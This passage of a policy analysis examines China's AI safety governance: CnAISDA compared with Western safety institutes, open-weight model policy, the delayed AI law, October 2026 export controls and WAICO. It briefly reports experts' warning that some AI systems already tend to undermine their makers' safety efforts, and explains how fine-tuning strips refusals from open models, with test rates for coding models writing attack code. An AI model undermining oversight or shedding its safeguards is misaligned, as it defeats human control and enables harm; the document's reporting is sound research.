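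The Commitments fit the idea of strategic signaling better than the binding rules do. They came out in Chinese and English seven weeks before the Paris summit, required little of the signatories and had no outside checks. In the Chinese preamble to the 2025 revision, self-discipline is key to winning the trust of "society" (社会), while in the English version it is key to winning the trust of "the international community". The pledge did attract favorable notice abroad. In February 2026, China Daily reported that the International AI Safety Report, a survey by a large group of experts, had highlighted it. But if the announcement had been the only goal, CAICT would not have needed to ask for details about teams and datasets.

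Western companies have not kept to the stricter text very well either. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to a Future of Life Institute review reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers could detect this because the companies had published their thresholds. The Chinese Commitments do not require companies to publish any.

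## China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up since 2023. In July 2025, when it was less than six months old, it hosted the meeting at which CAICT released the revised company pledge. Its members include many of the Chinese experts who worry most about frontier AI, but CnAISDA itself does not test models, which is the work the foreign institutes are best known for.

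### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed organization whose job is to reduce risks from AI. Researchers at the British and American institutes get new models from developers, often before public release, and try to make them help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack or the design of a pathogen. They also develop better tests and help write standards. Some work on "safety cases", in which a developer explains step by step why its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

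*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) counts ten jurisdictions that had launched AI safety institutes by February 2025. As the number grew, the original concern with catastrophe faded. France and India announced their institutes in January 2025 without raising the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

### From scientists' warnings to the Bletchley summit

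A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic AI risks in the late 2010s. In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee that wrote them. The norms had little visible effect on regulators, who were then busy with online content.

The scientists found a larger audience abroad. In May 2023 several of them signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The other founders were his colleague Zhang Yaqin, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California,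 Berkeley, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

At each dialogue, Chinese and foreign experts spend a few days agreeing on a joint statement. They have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, in April 2026, London. Their warnings have become more immediate. Earlier statements treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. But according to Concordia AI, the participants in Shanghai wrote in July 2025 that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts. In London they warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could have some of the cyberattack methods that only states have now.

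The British government invited China to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 despite fierce objections. China sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology. Along with the United States, the European Union and others, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Chinese experts then helped with the International AI Safety Report, which resulted from the summit. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the report's expert panel, and Zhang was a senior adviser.

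Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at the same summit. Until then, Chinese experts could take part in international work on AI safety as individuals. Now the work was moving into government institutes, and China didn't have one.

### A network without China

Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China was not among the countries that agreed there to build a network of safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. A few Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, but China had no formal role.

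Nobody outside the governments concerned seems to know why China was not in the network. DigiChina suggests that bureaucratic friction may have delayed a Chinese institute, that the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. Members of the Chinese delegation in Paris three months later thought the exclusion was deliberate, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. They believed the Biden administration had used the network to agree on common testing methods among Western countries and so set de facto rules without China. The network also had non-Western members and could not regulate anyone, but a country that missed the joint tests would have less say in how the others measured danger.

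### Competition for the role

At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese speakers on his panel welcomed it. In July, the Party called for AI safety oversight. Some experts took this as a sign that the leadership might approve an institute, although the Party's text did not mention one.

Several groups then tried to claim the role. A safety body opened in Shanghai in July and another, under Zeng Yi, in Beijing in September. Websites for a purported national institute also appeared. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", almost exactly the Chinese name that CnAISDA later took. But in early November, experts in Beijing said China had not yet announced its counterpart.

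The final arrangement gave none of the rivals the title. CnAISDA has eight members:

- **Universities:** Tsinghua and Peking
- **Research institutes:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- **Industry ministry bodies:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

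The new Beijing and Shanghai safety bodies are not on the list, but Zeng is one of CnAISDA's listed experts because he is also a professor at the Institute of Automation.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, attending as Xi's special envoy, led a much more senior delegation than the one China had sent to Bletchley. The delegation kept a low profile, and CnAISDA was the main Chinese news from the summit.

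The organization's Chinese name translates as the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络), but its English name is the "China AI Safety and Development Association." Singer and colleagues think the word order may be meant to stress safety to foreign audiences and development to domestic ones. "Association" may have been chosen to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes.

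The launch document also differs between its English and Chinese versions. In English, CnAISDA proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, it proposes only to give early warning of such systems. Setting a threshold is a stronger proposal because someone has to fix it in advance and notice when a model crosses it. In both versions, CnAISDA calls for the world to have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading, a striking position given that Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. It wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, with the safety institutes sharing their methods alongside it.

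Three Tsinghua figures stand out among the people behind CnAISDA. Yao, the scientist, said in Shanghai in 2024 that AI amounted to "a new species" far more powerful than people and would eliminate humanity if nobody acted. Xue advises the State Council on policy. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is not listed on CnAISDA's website but became its public voice. In a newspaper article on the launch, she asked the leading AI powers to keep catastrophic risks separate from their other disputes. She also defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that more people can find their faults.

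CnAISDA's ties to the state were unclear at first. Fu wrote that it had "government support" without naming an agency. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues guessed that the sponsor might be the NDRC, China's economic planning agency. Six weeks later Huo Fupeng, who heads an NDRC center on innovation, became the first official to say publicly that the founders had acted with the government's support. His statement made the guess more likely to be right but did not confirm it, because he did not say which part of the government he meant.

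CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own when AI Frontiers described it in October 2025. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English.

### Why China chose a network

A single institute would have forced the government to choose between Beijing and Shanghai, and between universities and ministry think tanks. With a network, every strong candidate could share the title and continue its own work. Singer and colleagues add that the leadership could also decide later who, if anyone, should test frontier models. Canada, France and India had already chosen similar arrangements.

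Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, was more critical. It said the design showed that no Chinese institution led on AI safety and that the government either had not decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were. The two explanations are compatible, because putting off a choice between institutions also puts off deciding what powers the chosen one should have.

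CCID's inclusion supports the idea that the government wanted balance. The center does little work on AI safety, but it coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative help or to advocate industrial development among members who care mainly about safety.

### Compared with the British and American institutes

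| | British institute | American institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Government body, founded in 2023 | Part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, founded in 2023 | Network of eight institutions, launched in 2025 |
| Mandate | Tests frontier models and studies their risks | Arranges tests with industry; develops guidelines and voluntary standards | Represents China in exchanges with foreign institutes |
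| Access to unreleased models | Yes, from leading developers | Yes, under agreements with five companies | None known |
| Money and staff | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Operating budget of $15 million | None of its own as of October 2025 |
| Testing | More than 30 frontier models by December 2025 | Evaluations before and after release | None of its own; some members test models |

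The British figures for money, staff and access come from the UK AI Security Institute, and the count of tested models comes from MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). At mid-2025 exchange rates, the British budget is about six times the American one. IFP, a Washington think tank, considers the American budget far too small for the institute's tasks.

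The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Trump administration replaced "safety" in the name with "standards", and the institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and it expanded its access to models in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in revised form.

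Money therefore explains only part of the difference. An institute with a modest budget can do useful work if developers share their models with it early. CnAISDA has no such arrangement, and its members are not publicly known to have one. Its most technically skilled member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also trains large models itself, so it would be judging its competitors.

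Open weights partly make up for this, because anyone can test an open model after its release. The Shanghai laboratory has done so, using software that the British institute wrote. But testing at that stage is too late to stop a dangerous release.

### Two conferences in Shanghai

CnAISDA's first large public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC in July 2025. It was the conference's first main session to deal explicitly with AI safety. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened it, and the speakers included Bengio, Yao, Xue and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. CnAISDA also hosted panels on subjects that were new to much of the audience, such as how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Apart from the revised company pledge, the plenary produced mostly discussion, but it put people who warn that AI could cause human extinction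 on an official stage with an NDRC official.

CnAISDA had little visible presence at the next global summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. A vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation, which was smaller and quieter than the one in Paris, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Xue heads, described the Chinese participants without mentioning CnAISDA. I-AIIG (2026) reports that one of its researchers attended a side event on frontier AI safety as an expert in the Chinese delegation. The summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, and the final declaration did not mention frontier AI, so CnAISDA had less reason to appear.

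The association's leading figures often work abroad under their other affiliations. On 30 April 2026, Xue and Zeng spoke about existential risk at a meeting on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. I-AIIG (2026) identifies them by their own institutes. An American politician may find it easier to host a professor than a representative of a Chinese government-backed association.

In July 2026 CnAISDA returned to WAIC and held a closed evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists guests from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think.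 Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a scale for rating how well an organization manages AI safety. The subjects were more technical than a year earlier, but the work was the members' own. I-AIIG mentions no joint test with a foreign institute and describes closer cooperation with such institutes as a future task.

American policy has made that cooperation harder. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI, one of the eight members, on the Entity List, which bars American organizations from supplying it with technology. The listing does not forbid conversation, but a lawyer may find it hard to say when a conversation about how to test an AI model becomes a transfer of technology.

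### Has WAICO taken its place?

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the day of CnAISDA's 2025 plenary. Li and later Xi backed WAICO, while CnAISDA was a network without staff, so one might have expected WAICO to replace it in representing China on AI safety.

WAICO had not displaced CnAISDA by the summer of 2026. WAICO's founding members signed its agreement on 16 July. CnAISDA held its evening meeting two days later, and I-AIIG still described CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes. WAICO also has a different role from CnAISDA, dealing mainly with access to AI for developing countries. As an organization of states, it cannot represent China alone. No major Western democracy has joined, and its members do not include the countries whose institutes test the most capable models. It also had little capacity to replace another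 body, since its leadership was still unsettled when SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) appeared in August.

However, political attention has clearly shifted to WAICO. Xi praised it in his speech, while CnAISDA, which had earlier held a plenary with a Nobel laureate, held a private evening event. WAICO could also move into CnAISDA's field. One contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* (2026) thinks that WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese and other models. Foreign governments might then have to deal with WAICO on safety standards.

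### Policy entrepreneurs or a seat at the table

Singer and colleagues focus mainly on the role of "policy entrepreneurs" in CnAISDA's story, meaning people who promote an idea for years and wait for a political opening. In their account, Yao, Xue, Fu and others took up a concern they shared with foreign scientists, used the summits to show that serious governments shared it too, and gained an official platform at home. DigiChina puts more weight on the state's wish to be included in international discussions, though Singer and colleagues also think this was probably the main reason for the government's support.

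The state's wish to be represented abroad best explains CnAISDA's timing and design. Experts had wanted an institute since at least June 2024, but none appeared until after the other countries' network had met without China. CnAISDA launched in Paris, with a website in English. It received the right to represent China but no power over Chinese companies, so the government gave up little by creating it, and it did not slow any company down. Rivalry with the United States matters here because Washington had led the network, which did not include China.

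CnAISDA most likely wrote about existential risk because Yao, Xue and their colleagues believed the risk was real. Yao and Xue had been writing about it since before Bletchley. The state's wish for a seat does not explain the emphasis on catastrophe well, because China could have claimed its seat with an institute like France's or India's. Such an institute would also have better suited the mood at the Paris summit, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

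It is harder to show that international attention raised these experts' standing at home, which was already high. Fu had been a vice minister, Xue was advising the cabinet, and Xi had praised Yao's work in a public letter in 2024. Their rank probably helped them get the international role. Singer and colleagues see a hint of growing influence in the Politburo's AI session of April 2025, but the lecturer there, Zheng Nanning, was not one of CnAISDA's leaders. In a speech at WAIC that July, Zheng did warn that AI in charge of its own training could escape human prediction and control, so the concern had either spread beyond the original group or arisen separately.

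Power over Chinese models would be better evidence of CnAISDA's influence than invitations to speak. Zhou Bowen, one of its listed experts, has come closest to having that power. He heads TC260's working group on AI safety standards, so he can help decide what Chinese companies should test for, but he cannot make them hand over a model before its release.

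## Industrial policy, open-weight models and the missing AI law

CnAISDA cost the Chinese government little. Industrial policy for AI costs far more, and it mainly aims to spread AI through the economy and end China's dependence on American chips and software. These aims have affected safety policy most in the general AI law, which the government planned and then postponed, and in the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download.

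### From DeepSeek-R1 to AI Plus

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price, and anyone could download it. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent in a day. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reported that commentators were asking whether US export controls had failed and whether America's lead had disappeared. It answered "a decisive no", but still considered R1 important.

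R1 showed China that a company short of chips could win customers and admiration abroad. Chinese models have since gained ground in other countries because they are cheap and keep improving, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The Politburo held its study session on AI three months after R1's release, and the State Council's AI Plus plan followed in August 2025.

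The State Council's AI Plus plan aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It calls for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It doesn't explain how to measure penetration, so an official could count every phone that comes with an AI assistant.

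The plan's passage on safety mentions opaque models, false answers and discrimination, and repeats Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It sets no numerical targets or deadlines for any of these. Provincial officials who have to report progress on AI Plus therefore have a percentage to reach for adoption but only a general instruction on safety.

Local governments also provide funding. In 2026 Beijing's city government was enrolling companies in a computing voucher program that helps pay for the use of AI chips, and other cities offered subsidies to attract developers. A second article in Lawfare argues that American sanctions can restrict inputs to Chinese AI but cannot affect these incentives.

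Chip policy is better evidence of the rivalry's influence than AI Plus. Much of AI Plus would make sense without an American rival, since any government might hope that AI will raise productivity.

### Self-reliance in chips and software

Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying even the advanced American chips that Washington allows them to buy. By April 2026 Nvidia had earned no revenue from its H200 chip in China, according to the newsletter AI Central. Smuggling cases had shown that Chinese companies badly wanted American chips, but Beijing preferred to steer that demand toward domestic suppliers.

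Those suppliers are growing. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, planned to double its capacity for 7-nanometer chips in 2026 and to begin trial production of more advanced 5-nanometer ones. It uses older-generation equipment that American officials had expected to be inadequate for such chips. Huawei began mass-producing its Ascend 950PR chip in April, with a target of 750,000 by the end of the year, and expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. DeepSeek's V4 model runs on the chip when answering users' questions.

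Most of these figures are plans, and chip counts do not measure the gap with the United States because chips differ in speed. A 2025 survey by the research group Epoch AI found that about 75 percent of the computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, and both countries have built a great deal since. In October 2026, Reuters judged that chip controls had helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies were finding ways to narrow the gap.

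Chinese laboratories have learned to work with less computing power. Graylin and colleagues describe the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but one that also takes up engineers' time, because they have to adapt models to domestic chips. They might otherwise spend that time making models better or safer.

The effort also includes software. A speaker on Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* says Chinese officials have hoped for 15 years to build an alternative to the American "tech stack" (the layers of hardware and software on which other products run) and to see it catch on abroad. Open-source code helps because a foreign government can't easily withdraw it. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Huawei built its own operating systems from such code in the 2010s, and China's 2021 five-year plan made open source a national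 priority.

### What happened to the AI law

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023 and listed a draft again in 2024, but in its 2025 plan it replaced the draft with general wording about legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The national legislature had never promised a single, comprehensive law, and its five-year program, adopted in September 2023, also referred only to healthy development. *AI Safety in China #24* concludes that a comprehensive law remains under consideration but is not an urgent priority.

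On 28 October 2025 the legislature instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, in the law's first revision since it took effect in 2017. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, supply data and computing power, improve ethics rules, strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, and use AI to manage cybersecurity. The article is in a chapter on how the state supports and promotes cybersecurity. *AI Safety in China #23* points out that it gives AI developers no new duties. A company that published a model able to write malicious software would therefore not violate Article 20, though it could violate other rules.

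Legal scholars have continued to push for a comprehensive AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhang Linghan each led a group that drafted a model law. In a long essay in late 2025, Zhou called the existing rules fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly enforced, and proposed a law covering AI from design to retirement. He also wanted to add a "safety valve" later that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of AI technologies that could threaten human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

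Experts were still drafting versions of an AI law in 2026, and Concordia AI covered a new round in its newsletter of 15 October, but none is an official bill. Meanwhile, the courts have begun to address liability without one. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Developers and providers owe more care when a system is more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots. But courts act after someone has been harmed, which is too late for the disasters Zhou has in mind.

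Competition is the obvious explanation for why China has not passed an AI law. The State Council dropped the draft a few months after DeepSeek's success, when officials had good reason not to burden companies that were catching up. In *Science*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, praised Chinese regulation for leaving room for innovation by exempting research and the open-sourcing of models. They wanted to simplify the existing rules, possibly in one law. In his essay, Zhou also attacks the idea that China can "develop first, regulate later", which suggests that some people hold it.

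Other explanations for the missing law are at least as plausible for the first two years. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers do not agree that a comprehensive law is necessary. Officials already had a workable method of regulating one technology at a time through narrow rules, which they can rewrite faster than a law. A general law would also have to settle which agency is in charge, and several agencies want influence over AI.

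Rivalry can also be a reason to legislate. Zhou argues that China needs strong regulation to gain influence over global rules, and the Party's study guide made a similar argument in 2024. Competition therefore probably explains why the law lost urgency in 2025 better than it explains why the legislature was never eager to pass it.

Ministries continued to regulate AI through binding rules despite the delay to the AI law. The delay has mattered more for models the public cannot use, since the filing rules do not cover them. The Party could presumably stop any Chinese laboratory, but without a law no agency is responsible for deciding when to do so.

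### Why companies give their models away

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that openness is a matter of degree. Most Chinese "open-source" models are only open-weight, because their developers usually keep the training data private.

Chinese companies release open-weight models largely for commercial reasons. Startups learned from DeepSeek's fame that an open release attracts investors and talented staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. Developers abroad who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may also buy more from Chinese cloud companies. Cheap, capable models that anyone can run also put pressure on the high prices of American competitors.

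Scarce computing power is another reason for Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A laboratory with 10,000 chips that needs 6,000 of them to answer users' questions, for example, has only 4,000 left to train its next model. If it publishes the weights, some users will run the model on their own chips or through another company's service, which frees more of the laboratory's chips for training. American chip controls have therefore unintentionally given Chinese companies an extra reason to release their models.

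Free release also makes training costs harder to recover, because a company can't charge for what it gives away. Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist that the research team favored openness, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. ByteDance publishes some models and keeps others closed.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open models also benefit the Chinese state by widening the market for domestic chips and spreading Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

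### Why an open release complicates safety

A developer normally trains a model to refuse dangerous requests after the model has learned from its original training data. The model learns to refuse but keeps the knowledge it already had. Someone who has the weights can train it further on examples of answers to dangerous questions until it stops refusing. This process, called fine-tuning, needs far less computing power than the original training.

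Developers cannot recall copies of a model after they publish its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says they lose control at that point. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* therefore proposes that companies release a model openly only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks.

Some Chinese models were fairly easy to misuse even with their safeguards in place. In November 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. When testers asked for attack code in ordinary language, as a non-expert would, 32.7 percent of attempts produced working code, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests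 that used more advanced tricks.

Chinese researchers are working on models that resist tampering. A team at South China University of Technology trained a model to give harmless but irrelevant answers to dangerous questions, so that a question about making a bomb might produce instructions for making coffee. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to answer properly also damages its general ability to follow instructions. Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities tried to erase dangerous knowledge from a model's internal workings so that retraining could not restore it. Both methods beat earlier ones on standard tests, but a patient attacker may find ways around them that those tests don't cover, and neither can protect a model that is already in circulation.

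### The debate of 2026

Chinese officials have so far accepted these risks, but in 2026 they began to reconsider. From June the commerce ministry led closed-door talks with the NDRC and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The only public written proposal was an unofficial one from a roundtable of legal scholars. Trivium China reported that by late July regulators were also consulting chip companies.

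One of the two worries behind these talks was misuse. Anthropic's Mythos had shown how much a frontier model could speed up cyberattacks, and Chinese open models were improving quickly. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, quotes analysts who thought regulation might soon change because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were closing the gap. Zhou, Zhang and their co-authors had already suggested in *Science* a more cautious approach to frontier models, because criminals might misuse open ones in extreme ways.

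The other worry was that China might give away an advantage, and keeping the best models at home would mainly address that worry. It would also make misuse by foreigners harder, but a criminal inside China could still download any model that a company published there.

The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, Xi told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). But the article argues that limits on openness may now be necessary. The Jamestown Foundation expects "tiered governance", with stricter rules for some open models than for others. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* describes China's commitment to open AI as real but dependent on conditions that may not last.

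### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. According to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others concern medicine and solar power. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, for which exporters would need a license.

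The proposed AI bans are fairly narrow. They include technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data, agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or core government work, and some designs for stacked chips. AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities would be restricted rather than banned.

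The treatment of models in the restricted class depends on whether the technology itself leaves China. The table is based on the commerce ministry's explanations, as Xinhua reported them.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Lets them run a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls |
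| Uses or shares technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source for the first time | Automatic license, almost as soon as the company applies |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic license |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary license |

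Open release therefore remains possible, and the proposal makes it easier than some private sales. A company could put a new restricted model on the internet under an automatic license but might have to wait for permission to install the same model at one foreign bank. If the main purpose were to prevent misuse, the open release should face the stricter rule, because anyone could download the model, whereas the bank is a known customer.

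A temporary registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the ministries adopt a final catalogue. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign ownership or control. The form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the purpose and the expected value. This information is more useful to a trade official than to a safety tester. The form also fits open releases poorly because they have no single recipient.

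Six days later, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The speed suggests that the state wanted to calm foreign users. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the flow of models, but was not doing so. The headline of Concordia AI's newsletter likewise called the controls "not the end of open weight". The public could comment until 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December.

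The ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI controls. In published answers to reporters, its spokesperson warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against infrastructure, defense and government systems. The spokesperson also said the controls would help keep AI under human control. Xinhua quoted the ministry as saying such revisions were routine and not aimed at any country.

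Safety concerns explain the ban on malicious-code technology well. Protecting Chinese industry better explains the rest of the catalogue, because it includes solar-cell production, which is unrelated to runaway AI. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the revision would keep core technologies from leaving the country. The ministry also promised to ease exports for cooperation among WAICO members, which gives Beijing something to offer its partners. Rivalry and safety both shaped the proposal, but the safety part has almost no practical effect on open models yet.

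### When development and safety conflict

Chinese officials say that development and safety support each other, and sometimes they do. A foreign bank is more likely to buy a Chinese model that resists attack, and fewer accidents mean less public pressure for strict rules. Cases where the two conflicted and officials had to give something up are a better test of the claim.

Beijing has put other goals ahead of development several times. Companies may not launch a public chatbot that fails the political content tests, even under competitive pressure. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba closed popular features because of the companion rules. To promote self-reliance, Beijing also kept Chinese laboratories short of Nvidia chips that would have helped them in 2026. That last choice put *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, ahead of short-term growth, but the aim was secure supply chains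 rather than safe AI.

China has usually put AI development ahead of safety when dealing with frontier risks. The government postponed the AI law, and with it any power like Zhou's safety valve. After coding models did poorly in CAICT's tests, companies kept releasing stronger ones. Reuters reports that the hacking abilities of Mythos worried Beijing and also prompted Chinese companies to try to build similar models.

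China gave its clearest refusal in September 2026, when several American AI leaders called for slower development of frontier models. Its foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The second phrase suggests that Beijing distrusted the proposal partly because it came from the United States. Donald Trump also rejected limits on AI that month. Still, the Chinese officials who had warned at Davos about a disorderly race did not propose a slowdown on their own terms.

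These cases suggest that political control, the protection of children and secure supply chains can all override growth, while the dangers of frontier models rank lower. Those dangers can justify research, guidance and a registration form, but there is no known case of Chinese regulators using them to stop the open release of a model.

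## The Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Like its industrial policy, China's proposals to other governments focus more on spreading AI than on its dangers. Xi announced the first of them, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in Beijing in October 2023. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025, the same day Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the organization.

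### The Initiative of 2023

In the Initiative, a short statement of principles, China asked governments to keep AI under human control, to test and assess AI systems according to risk, and to respect each other's sovereignty and laws. It also opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, a complaint about the American chip controls that Washington had tightened the day before. China wanted developing countries to have more say, and it supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

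SESEC sees two of the principles as the groundwork for WAICO. One is national sovereignty over how a country uses AI, which also protects a government that censors its chatbots. The other is that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN so that poor countries do not fall further behind. Neither principle has much to do with preventing accidents with powerful models.

### The Action Plan's 13 points

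WAIC, the annual Shanghai conference, released the Action Plan. The text, available in English translation as Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not name the Initiative but shares several of its principles, such as respect for sovereignty. Its stated aim is to help carry out two UN agreements from September 2024, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact annexed to it.

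| Subject | Points | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 | Promote AI in industry and public services; build open-source communities; share data; save energy |
| Access for poorer countries | 4, 11 and 12 | Build networks and data centers; carry out the UN's digital agreements; offer training and joint laboratories |
| Standards and cooperation | 8 and 13 | Agree on technical standards through existing international bodies; encourage companies and researchers to exchange experience |
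| Safety | 10 | Assess and grade risks; test systems; share warnings |

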